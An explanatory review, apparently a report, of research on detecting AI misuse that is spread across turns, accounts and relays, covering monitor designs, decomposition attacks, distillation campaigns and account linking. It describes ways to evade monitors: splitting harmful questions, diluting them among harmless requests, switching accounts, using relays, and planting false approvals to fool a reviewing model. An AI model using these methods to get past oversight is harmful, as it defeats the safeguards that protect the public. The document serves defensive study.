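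People who are learning about something also tend to move from general questions to specific ones. One harmless conversation in Shen and colleagues' data starts with the sociology of drug trafficking, goes on to family networks across borders, and ends with the times and places that border enforcement tends to miss. Qwen3Guard blocked it at the first turn, the sequential monitor at the second, and GPT-5.2 at the third. TurnGate let it finish. (Its designers chose the example.)

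A false-positive rate depends heavily on which harmless conversations the researchers include. DeepContext's 3.5% comes from general chats, instructions and requests to use software tools, most of which probably look nothing like an attack. TurnGate's 17% comes from harmless conversations designed to resemble attacks. Neither figure predicts the rate on a real service, where ordinary chats are common and suspicious-looking research is rarer. Still, interrupting a chemist or a security tester every sixth conversation would make the product hard to use.

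Real conversations would be the best test, but few have reliable labels. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a method that tracks how a conversation drifts in meaning and how much sensitive information it collects. The paper tests this method on only 59 conversations per class from WildChat and acknowledges that this sample is too small for reliable statistics. Even if a monitor flagged none of 59 harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 5%.

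Artificial conversations are easier to label and produce in bulk, but a monitor trained on them may learn patterns specific to the program that wrote them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also tested how well TurnGate worked on subjects it wasn't trained on. When they trained it on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity, it missed 41% of chemistry attacks, compared with 12% when they trained it on chemistry. But TurnGate also reduced the success of attacks in 10 of 12 categories taken from other collections, so some of what it learned was useful beyond its training data.

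### When the attacker can try again

TurnGate missed 18% of attacks in recorded conversations, where the attacker couldn't respond to being blocked. Shen and colleagues also tested it against an attacking program that could return to an earlier point and try a different question whenever TurnGate blocked an answer. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time with one round of five attempts and almost 68% of the time with five rounds. TurnGate still did better than its best rival, which allowed about 77% of attacks after five rounds.

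TurnGate evaluates each attempt without considering earlier ones. The running total and DeepContext's hidden state also reset in each new conversation. A person who has been blocked several times can therefore start again with a clean record, unless the provider keeps a history across conversations.

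## What does the history of one account reveal?

The history of an account can reveal a purpose that the user never states in any one conversation. Brown and colleagues begin their 2025 study with a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel that January. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain bullets and whether Arizona allows fireworks. A sports shooter might ask about the bullets, and a family planning a party about the fireworks. Someone who saw all the questions coming from one account would have a reason to look closer, though the questions alone would not prove a plan.

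A monitor that works on whole accounts needs a way to select what to keep, because months of conversations are too long for a language model to read at once. It also depends on the provider knowing that the conversations belong to the same person.

### A test made of questions that models refuse

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much a decomposition attack helps an attacker and how easily a monitor can detect it, but existing collections of dangerous questions were unsuitable. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so nobody would need to disguise them by splitting them up. In HarmBench, a second collection, weak models could do most of the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks after a simple jailbreak, so an attacker would not need help from a stronger model.

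The new test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), went through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 answered each new question. Brown and colleagues kept it only if all three gave the same answer.
3. They kept only questions that Anthropic's safety-trained Claude Sonnet models refused.
4. They kept only questions that the weaker models Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B got wrong in at least four runs out of five.

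Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the second step, 1,227 passed the third, and 50 biology questions remained. An appendix instead lists 7,500 candidates across three rounds, but by either count about 1% or fewer survived. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. An answer counted as correct if three models agreed on it, so some of the "right" answers could be mistakes that the models share.

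In the attack, Qwen2.5-7B splits a question into harmless-looking ones, puts these to a stronger model and uses the replies to choose an answer. Brown and colleagues call the benefit "misuse uplift":

uplift = share of questions answered correctly with the attack − share the weak model answers correctly alone

When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The best of four jailbreaks raised accuracy to 18.7%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3%, and to 50.6% after Brown and colleagues trained the small model on 700 harmless examples of good splitting. When the small model answered its own split questions, it got about 30% right, not much better than guessing among four options.

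Splitting had the largest advantage over jailbreaks on models that refuse often. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less, and the best jailbreak did better against it (88.7%) than splitting did (82.0%). The uplift also depends on which model the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help. Even perfect monitoring of GPT-5 accounts would not have lowered the score of an attacker with a model like that on this test.

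### Keeping the latest requests, or the most suspicious ones

To measure how much a single request reveals, Brown and colleagues split WMDP questions in the same way and tested whether a detector could tell the harmful fragments from the harmless ones. This is hard because the harmless fragments also come from questions about sensitive subjects, and a fragment counts as harmful because of the question it came from, regardless of its own content. For example, one cybersecurity question about stealing documents produced a fragment asking how to make sure an uploaded file isn't a malicious script, which is what a careful web developer would ask.

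They then moved from judging requests to judging users. Their simplest monitor reads a window of about 30 of the account's latest requests. It works well when half of an attacker's requests are harmful. But an attacker who knows about the window can send harmless requests between the harmful ones. If one request in every 40 is harmful and these are evenly spaced, a window of 30 never holds more than one, so the monitor has to judge each harmful request without seeing the others.

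The second monitor keeps a buffer of the 30 requests with the highest harm scores, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most harmful request, and labels the user harmful or benign. If it labels the user harmful, the service denies that user's later requests. This adds only one model call per request.

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on artificial histories of 10 to 400 requests. A harmless user had sent only harmless requests, while a harmful user had mixed some split requests into harmless ones. The AUCs were:

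| Detector | What it reads | Jailbreaks | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, off the shelf | one request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attacks | one request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on the attacks | buffer | – | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | one request | – | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | buffer | – | 0.86 |

Training the detector helped, but the conditions favoured the defender. The detector learned from a fifth of the requests, and the same small model generated both the training and test requests. Even then, split requests remained harder to detect than jailbreaks after the same training.

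Llama-3-70B was worse than the trained classifier at judging single requests but clearly better once it could read a buffer of requests. Choosing suspicious requests and working out what they have in common seem to be different skills, and the second may need a more capable model.

Harmless traffic weakens the buffer too, because a request has to score highly to get in. At an AUC of 0.76, a random harmless request outscores a random harmful one 24% of the time. In a history of 400 requests, ten of them harmful, an average of about 94 harmless requests would rank above any given harmful one, and the buffer has room for only 30. A few of the ten would probably get in, but the model would have to recognise the plan from those few, mixed in with the most alarming-looking harmless requests.

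Brown and colleagues acknowledge that diluting an attack in this way can still raise the false-positive rate significantly for every classifier they tried. An appendix gives the precision at a threshold that catches 90% of harmful cases. When one request in ten was harmful, 19% of the buffer's flags were correct, compared with 16% for a check of single requests. At one in a thousand, the figures were 14% and 0.3%. (The appendix labels the remaining flags a "false-positive rate", but they are the share of flags that were wrong. The share of harmless users flagged could be much lower.)

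The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19% even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful, which may be a sign of weakness rather than of strength, as Brown and colleagues take it to be. In a history of 400 requests at that rate, about nine out of ten "harmful" users would not have sent a single harmful request. No monitor could pick them out, so catching 90% of them would mean flagging nearly everyone. Unless this test used much longer histories, the precision at that rate is probably just the proportion of harmful users in the sample. Precision was about the same at the other rates, so the buffer may not have been much use at a threshold that catches 90% of harmful users. The AUC of 0.86 is better evidence that the buffer works, but it doesn't measure how many honest customers would lose access.

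### Summarising a history in stages

A buffer works well for misuse in which some requests look worse than others. In a click farm, which fakes clicks on advertisements to collect money, every request may look the same. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be running a click farm or testing the website, and thirty examples out of ten thousand might not be enough to tell which.

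Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's solution. Each interaction may contain images and hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model first condenses it into a summary of a few hundred tokens, which records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use.

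Three hundred interactions of 100,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, far too much to read at once. Summarising each interaction in 300 tokens reduces the total to 90,000. Unlike a buffer, the report can draw on every interaction, so it can show that a user clicked on the same advertisement all week.

The instructions for the report define levels of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a level, and Anthropic uses it to decide which reports its staff should read. The model also has to point out obvious harm that the instructions don't cover. In one case, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had listed. A score from a classifier trained on known kinds of misuse would be less likely to reveal this.

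Each report cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report describes a possible violation, they read the cited requests and a random sample of the user's other requests. The random sample helps because a model could support a mistaken conclusion by citing only the requests that fit it.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. At those rates, a history of 300 interactions would include about twelve summaries that were too inaccurate and six that left out too much. The second stage can't recover details that the first summary omits. A few errors may not matter in a pattern that repeats hundreds of times, but they could hide a plan that depends on three unusual requests.

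These percentages also don't measure how well the system finds harmful users. Sumers and colleagues say they calculated precision and recall for the reports against the reviewers' judgement, but don't give the results. The recall figure would be hard to interpret because the reviewers read the report first, and read the requests only if the report looked worrying. They would rarely have discovered misuse that the report had missed.

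Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse of the feature, which was new and still clumsy, or the system may have missed some.

### When the account belongs to another company

The buffer and the staged summaries both need requests sorted by user. When people use a chatbot directly, the provider can sort requests by login. When they use another company's product built on the model, the provider relies on that company to tell its users apart.

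OpenAI's safety identifier is meant for this, but how well it works depends on how builders use it. If a product derives the identifier from an email address, anyone who signs up with a second address gets an unrelated identifier and an empty history. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, so their history ends with the session. Builders who use more than one of OpenAI's interfaces also have to send the same identifier for a given user to each, or one person will look like two.

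OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs more checks, a milder step than blocking an identifier. Builders are responsible for stopping a blocked person from opening a new account. OpenAI advises them to require registration and says that asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further.

Another company may sit between the user and the model provider. OpenRouter, which offers different providers' models through one service, asks its customers to send a stable identifier for each end user. When a provider requires a user's identity, OpenRouter includes this identifier in a scrambled one of its own, according to its *User Tracking* documentation. If a customer sends no identifiers, all its users share one identity, and a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account.

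Some resellers may hide the user from the provider completely. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays, services that forward users' requests to a model provider. All 20 sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. People use relays because they are often cheaper, accept convenient forms of payment or offer models that aren't available in the user's region. A relay can read and change each request and chooses where to send it. Unless the relay passes on a reliable identifier, the provider can't tell one of the relay's customers from another.

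An account's history can mislead when a relay uses it to pass on requests from many customers. If the relay sends everything through one account, a buffer of the thirty most suspicious requests would draw on all its customers, who together would look like one very dangerous person. If it spreads its traffic over many accounts, one customer's requests could end up in several histories, none of which looks suspicious. Sun and colleagues likewise find that, for grouping in general, merging unrelated users leads to false blocks, and splitting an attacker's requests can let the attack through.

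Wu and colleagues did not test whether relays hide misuse, but their results suggest that providers should be careful about trusting what a relay passes on. In the first round of tests, four relays returned requests to use a tool even though the user had switched tools off, though none did so in the second round. A relay that loses or changes a user's settings could do the same to an identifier. The study also excluded relays that require payment in cryptocurrency, which would probably appeal most to users who want to stay anonymous.

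### Verified access for security work

Providers can also ask users to prove who they are before giving them access to riskier capabilities. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, where an attacker and a professional tester may need the same help. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and has since added more levels.

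The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above standard access. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue gives approved users versions of general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, that refuse defensive work less often. Daybreak Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* guide. It offers models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can look for unknown software flaws and develop ways to exploit them.

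Individuals must show a government ID and pass "know your customer" checks like those at banks. OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members without one go back to standard access. The ID check connects a person to the account, and the passkey makes it much harder for someone else to take over the account.

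The rules are also meant to keep many people from sharing one approved account. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* page, which describes the programme's older GPT-5.5 access levels, bans members from reselling access, forwarding other people's requests or building the access into a product for customers. Organisations have to use a separate workspace for their internal security work. Without these rules, a verified company could pass on requests from outsiders, and its verified identity would not show who had written them.

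### What identity checks are worth

An identity check helps an account monitor mainly by making a history harder to abandon. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who moves between accounts needs new payment details and has to pass any verification again, and that the switching itself may look unusual. Sun and colleagues' finding about recognisable groups applies here too. A request for an exploit from a new, unverified account stands out more if most professional testers have verified accounts, but not if most of them also use new ones.

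Verification can also prevent false alarms. A reviewer who sees a user looking for flaws in a bank's network has less reason to worry if that user has been approved for security testing, but still needs to know whether the bank agreed to the testing.

An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude that they worked for security firms, and a check would have forced them to support that claim with documents. This might stop a casual criminal, but a state-sponsored group could perhaps set up a real company or recruit somebody who had already passed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that together with other safeguards they meaningfully reduce the risk. To test whether they do reduce it, OpenAI would have to compare misuse among verified and unverified users with access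 to the same capabilities, which is difficult when only verified users get them.

The checks burden people who have done nothing wrong. They have to give identity documents to Persona, the company that runs the checks, and get a hardware key if they don't have one. They also have to describe their work to OpenAI, which may still refuse them access. A consultant can use this access to test a client's systems with permission, but a small firm that sells a scanning tool can't build the tool on it. Hobbyists and students may find it harder to show a professional need, and some people may lack the required identity documents. When OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted its newest models, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would need photo ID from a permitted country.

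The benefit to members depends on their tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of one set of cybersecurity requests with standard safeguards and 2% in the Daybreak Blue version. The set may have contained mostly offensive work, which Blue was never meant to help with. But a defender whose work resembled those requests would have gained very little by going through the checks.

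Requiring users to verify their identity seems reasonable for a small group of capabilities that could do serious damage, because most people never need them and those who do can often show why. It would be harder to justify for ordinary chatbot use, where millions of people would have to give up their anonymity so the provider could track a few of them more reliably. Even when verification is limited to dangerous capabilities, attackers can use a verified account for the work that looks legitimate and send the rest from other accounts.

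## How far can a monitor detect misuse spread over many accounts?

A monitor can detect misuse spread over many accounts if the accounts have something in common that the provider can see, such as a payment method, similar requests or coordinated timing. Each of these signals can also make honest customers look like part of one operation, because they too share offices, software and interests. If an attacker's accounts have nothing visible in common, no analysis of the requests can reliably connect them.

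### The campaigns to copy Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

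The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account. A legitimate company's software might send that many requests in a day, so volume alone would not have made an average account stand out.

The wording of a single request would not have helped a monitor much either. In one example, the prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning, which any consultant might write. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

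Anthropic cites different evidence for each campaign:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

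Some of this evidence links accounts to one another, and some links them to a particular company. A shared payment method can link two accounts without revealing who controls them. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, so the switch would be weak evidence of misuse on its own.

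Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Banning accounts one at a time did little to stop such a network, because a new account replaced each one Anthropic banned.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it has not published the underlying records. It competes with the three companies and uses the same announcement to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. Like Anthropic's other threat reports, the announcement gives no false-positive rate.

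### Grouping similar requests as they arrive

Investigators can compare payment methods after a campaign has begun. To interrupt misuse while it is happening, a monitor has to compare each new request with requests from other accounts before the model answers. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 does this by comparing content, in five steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
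2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. **Assign.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Collect.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious entries, whichever accounts they came from. The monitor removes duplicates and sorts the rest by suspicion score.
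5. **Review.** If there is enough evidence, a language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it.

The third step uses a simple calculation. If e is the embedding of the new request and c_j is the centre of cluster j, the monitor picks the cluster with the highest value of

⟨e, c_j⟩,

which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If even the highest value is below a set threshold, the monitor starts a new cluster.

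Clustering stored conversations makes the search fast enough for live use. If a service had grouped a million conversations into 5,000 clusters, the monitor would need 5,000 comparisons for each new request rather than a million.

A request gets a review if its own score is fairly high but not high enough for an immediate refusal. It also gets a review if the k highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold and at least k entries in the cluster each score above a minimum.

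Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. If requests from three accounts score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.6, which triggers a review even though no request looks very suspicious alone. Scores of 0.8, 0.38 and 0.38 also add up to more than 1.5, but they don't trigger a review because two are below the minimum. The minimum prevents one alarming request from making a whole group look suspicious.

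The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because the text mentions software flaws or security competitions.

### What the monitor caught in mixed traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cybersecurity tasks that an attacking program had divided among AI agents in separate accounts. They mixed 50 of these campaigns with recordings of ordinary coding and web tasks, using either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, the monitor had to find 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations.

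The standard monitor used the same language model to judge one conversation at a time:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, fewer refusals | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, fewer refusals | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more refusals | 85.0% | 4.30% |
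| 100 | Standard, more refusals | 85.0% | 9.01% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns with less than half as many false alarms as the standard monitor. But it still flagged 4.30% of the 27,200 harmless conversations, or about 1,170, which is more than four times the number of harmful conversations.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because its figures come from different false-positive rates. At those rates, the stateful monitor caught 6 to 12 percentage points more campaigns than the standard one at the lower ratio of harmless to harmful conversations, and about 11 points more at the higher ratio. The figures do show that good recall requires refusing a larger share of harmless conversations as the ratio rises.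 At the lower ratio, the stateful monitor could catch 87.2% of campaigns with at most 3.09% of harmless conversations refused, but at the higher ratio, catching 85.0% meant refusing 4.30%. A large service could have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The size of the advantage also depends on the test. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the standard monitor caught about 20% of the divided attacks at modest false-positive rates, compared with 55% or more in this one.

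Brown and colleagues claim that the stateful monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier, but some of this improvement may come from missing fewer campaigns rather than from catching them sooner. At the higher ratio, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Both figures count a missed campaign as if the monitor had detected it at the very end. Their label, "TTD99", suggests that they are 99th percentiles. If so, missed campaigns probably determine them almost completely, because even the stateful monitor missed 15%.

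For about 99% of requests, users waited only slightly longer with the stateful monitor than with the standard one. The rest took longer, mainly because a second model had to review them.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues also gave six people two months to attack the monitor. The testers could see its suspicion scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs.

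The testers found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Brown and colleagues therefore changed the monitor to look at several related clusters together. The testers also found that ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries reduced this problem.

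Some testers tried to mislead the reviewing model by planting false approvals in the material it reads. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the other 116, so this weakness remains.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed for them. People looking for a jailbreak tend to reuse versions of the same attempt in new sessions, even when they change accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after about 8,000 tokens.

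The test provides less evidence about how the monitor would handle legitimate security work. Its rules prohibited tasks like those in security competitions and allowed ordinary software development and defensive work. Since the harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks, the monitor could do well partly by detecting requests about breaking into systems. On a real service, professional testers would send similar requests, which would end up in the same clusters as an attacker's. According to the reviewing model's instructions, the test's policy can block legitimate defensive work.

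### Finding the rest of a campaign by timing

Grouping by content is less useful when a campaign's questions look like everyone else's. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) instead links accounts by when requests arrive and answers finish. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

A campaign that uses many accounts needs a dispatcher, which is code that decides which account sends the next request. It also needs workers, which are copies of a program that usually waits for one answer before sending the next request. If eight workers share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one becomes idle, another soon becomes busy. Forty unrelated users would each be busy or idle regardless of the others.

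Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = Var(N) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(X_M)].

Here X₁ to X_M are the numbers of requests in progress on each of M accounts, N is their total, and Var means variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. R is about 1 for unrelated users and lower for accounts that take turns, because a rise on one account tends to offset a fall on another.

If each worker is busy for a fraction p of the time and sends its requests to random accounts, then

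R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

With 40 accounts and workers that are busy 80% of the time, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would for unrelated users.

The most useful application starts from a few accounts that another alarm has already flagged. The provider then gives every other active account three scores:

- how often it is busy while the flagged accounts are idle
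- how often it starts a request within a second of a flagged account's answer ending, or the reverse
- how often it is busy at the same time as the flagged accounts

The method chooses among the scores by leaving out one flagged account at a time and checking which score ranks that account highest. This requires no examples of confirmed campaigns.

Khilar tested the method on 742 accounts sharing a small test server. Given 20% of a group's accounts, within 20 minutes it ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four kinds of group. In three of these, software divided the work by picking accounts at random, matching each task to a fixed account, or sending each request from two accounts and keeping the faster answer. The fourth was a simulated honest company. Other ways of sharing accounts gave AUCs of 0.64 to 0.81. In an earlier run, the method did no better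 than chance (an AUC of 0.5) at linking agents that used one account for each task.

The results remained strong on more realistic traffic. Khilar added simulated groups to three one-hour samples of real records from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models. Each sample had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. Detection AUCs for the same four kinds of group ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. For two of the three hours, Khilar finalized the code and recorded predictions before looking at the data.

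A high AUC doesn't make it safe to ban every account near the top of the ranking. In a test with 703 accounts, the ranking had an AUC of 0.97 for one simulated campaign of 40 accounts. If the provider had banned the top 40 accounts, only 72% of them would have belonged to the campaign, and about 11 would have been banned by mistake.

A content alarm can supply the first flagged accounts. In earlier work that Khilar cites, also by Khilar, one identified 12 to 31% of a campaign's accounts, with a precision of 94 to 100%. Khilar also quotes Anthropic, which reported in October 2026 that its classifiers often ban accounts used for copying within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. During those two hours, timing could help identify accounts whose questions had not triggered the classifiers.

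### Searching without a suspect

Timing is less reliable when the provider has no flagged accounts to start from. Khilar searched all the accounts in the Chutes records for a simulated campaign that used its accounts in a fixed order, and failed to find it in any of the three hours. With more accounts, more of them will be busy at similar times by chance, so the provider has to watch for longer before a real pattern stands out.

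The search found a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, almost all to the same model. If a program had divided the requests among these accounts at random, their counts would typically have differed from the average by about 14. The actual counts were so even that one program was probably assigning requests to the accounts in turn. Khilar could not tell who ran the program or whether it broke any rules.

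A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by finishing randomly chosen answers a fraction of a second late. If the same worker sends its next request from another account, that request will also arrive late when it follows a delayed answer. Because the delays are random, the provider can calculate exactly how likely this pattern would be if the accounts were unrelated.

Delaying half of all answers by 150 milliseconds made the average answer take 76 milliseconds longer. Khilar recommends delaying answers only for accounts already under suspicion. The experiment is also easier for an attacker to defeat than some methods that only observe traffic.

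### An honest company can look like a campaign

Khilar writes that timing can show that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it. In Khilar's tests, the access keys of an honest company were easier to link than those of any campaign, with an AUC of 1.00. The company had four workers sharing one queue of jobs across ten keys, and the classifier gave it the same label as a campaign that picks accounts at random.

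When all the keys belong to one paying customer, the provider already knows that they are connected. The difficulty comes from honest groups with separate accounts, such as a reseller's customers or a team that shares credentials. If c campaigns and b honest groups share accounts in this way, and a search finds all of them, its precision is

c / (c + b).

With equal numbers, half of the groups it finds are campaigns. With ten honest groups for every campaign, only 9% are.

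The provider can avoid most of this problem by starting from accounts that a content alarm has flagged, because it then already has some evidence of copying. But if the alarm flagged an honest company by mistake, the provider will find the rest of that company's accounts from timing just as easily. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to decide which accounts to investigate, and not to ban accounts automatically.

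Khilar wrote both the simulated campaigns and the tools for detecting them, so independent tests would be valuable. Of 68 predictions recorded in advance, 52 held, and the paper lists the failures. It also proves that some ways of using accounts produce exactly the same timestamps as independent honest customers, so no timing test can tell the two apart, however long the provider watches.

### When the records are identical

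Sun and colleagues show that the same problem can affect everything a provider records about requests. Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C, which together complete a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers who each need only one piece, or to one person who combines the answers on a private computer. The wording, times and account details are identical in both cases.

Any monitor that works from these records will make the same decisions in both worlds. Allowing all three requests gives the attacker in the second world everything they need, but refusing one also means refusing an innocent stranger in the first. A larger model or a better summary would not help, because its output would be the same in both worlds. Checking the answers would not reveal who later combines them either.

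It is possible to calculate how many honest users a provider would have to refuse. Sun and colleagues considered the best possible monitor, with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplies. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that the monitor can guarantee for every task is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the number of matching harmless requests that the monitor refuses, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every task. A matching request asks for a piece that the attacker also needs.

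In one test setting, Sun and colleagues' 91 tasks had 365 pieces in total, each matched with one harmless request. Withholding one piece is enough to stop a task. But the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request for that piece from the matching harmless request, so it has to refuse both. To stop every task, it must refuse 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%.

To halve the attacks' success rate, the monitor has to refuse about 12.5% of the harmless requests. Refusing requests at random would mean refusing about 16% of them. The monitor does somewhat better because it can concentrate on one piece of each task.

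The share of requests a monitor must refuse depends on the harmless traffic. In a larger set of 11,393 matching requests, some pieces were less popular than others, so the monitor could stop every task by refusing the least popular piece of each. This meant refusing 17.54% of matching requests.

The share of harmless requests refused fell to about 0.80% when those requests came from established groups that the monitor could recognise. The attacker's requests came from new groups, so the monitor could refuse newcomers without affecting many honest users. But this defence worked only when the attacker had a single attempt. With 1% of matching requests refused, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen.

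### Recognising a request without knowing who sent it

Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical monitors, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None reliably stopped attacks within those limits once attackers could try again.

Five of the eight scoring methods recognised what a request was for well enough to tell requests for needed pieces from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. Some also told an attacker's requests from matching harmless ones, but only by relying on a phrase that the researchers' software had added to every harmless request. Without that phrase, their AUCs fell to about 0.5.

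For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated that a monitor would stop every task without refusing any harmless requests if it knew who would combine the answers. The practical monitors lacked this information, and better recognition of requests could not make up for it.

One of the eight, based on Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor, blocked nothing. Sun and colleagues' version used a small reviewing model, and the threshold chosen to limit false refusals was too high for any cluster to reach, so this was not a fair test of the original.

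### What would lift the limit

The limit applies only if honest people ask for the same pieces as the attacker, from accounts that look just as new and unconnected. The attacker's accounts must also have nothing in common that the provider can see, and the attacker must be able to combine the answers out of the provider's sight. Sun and colleagues tested this with artificial programming tasks and acknowledge that public data don't show how often real traffic meets these conditions.

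The campaigns Anthropic described did not meet these conditions. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and the prompts in all three campaigns differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. The clustering test was also easier for the monitor, because the attack requests resembled one another and most of the harmless traffic was about something else. Its results are therefore compatible with the limit, but they don't show how well the monitor would work if honest users asked for the same things as attackers.

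Reliable ways to link accounts would help most directly. A payment record or an identity check can show that two accounts belong to the same person even when their requests have nothing in common. Other companies may also have useful evidence, and Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Reports of what happened afterwards could help too. If a victim reports a break-in, investigators can look for accounts that asked for help with each part of it.

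Making new accounts expensive would limit how often an attacker can try again. Suppose an attacker needs four pieces and may have to try sixteen times for each, using a new account every time. The 64 accounts this could take would cost almost nothing if accounts are free, but $1,280 if each costs $20 to set up. A well-funded company might still pay that, and the $20 fee might keep out a student with an honest question who can't afford even one account.

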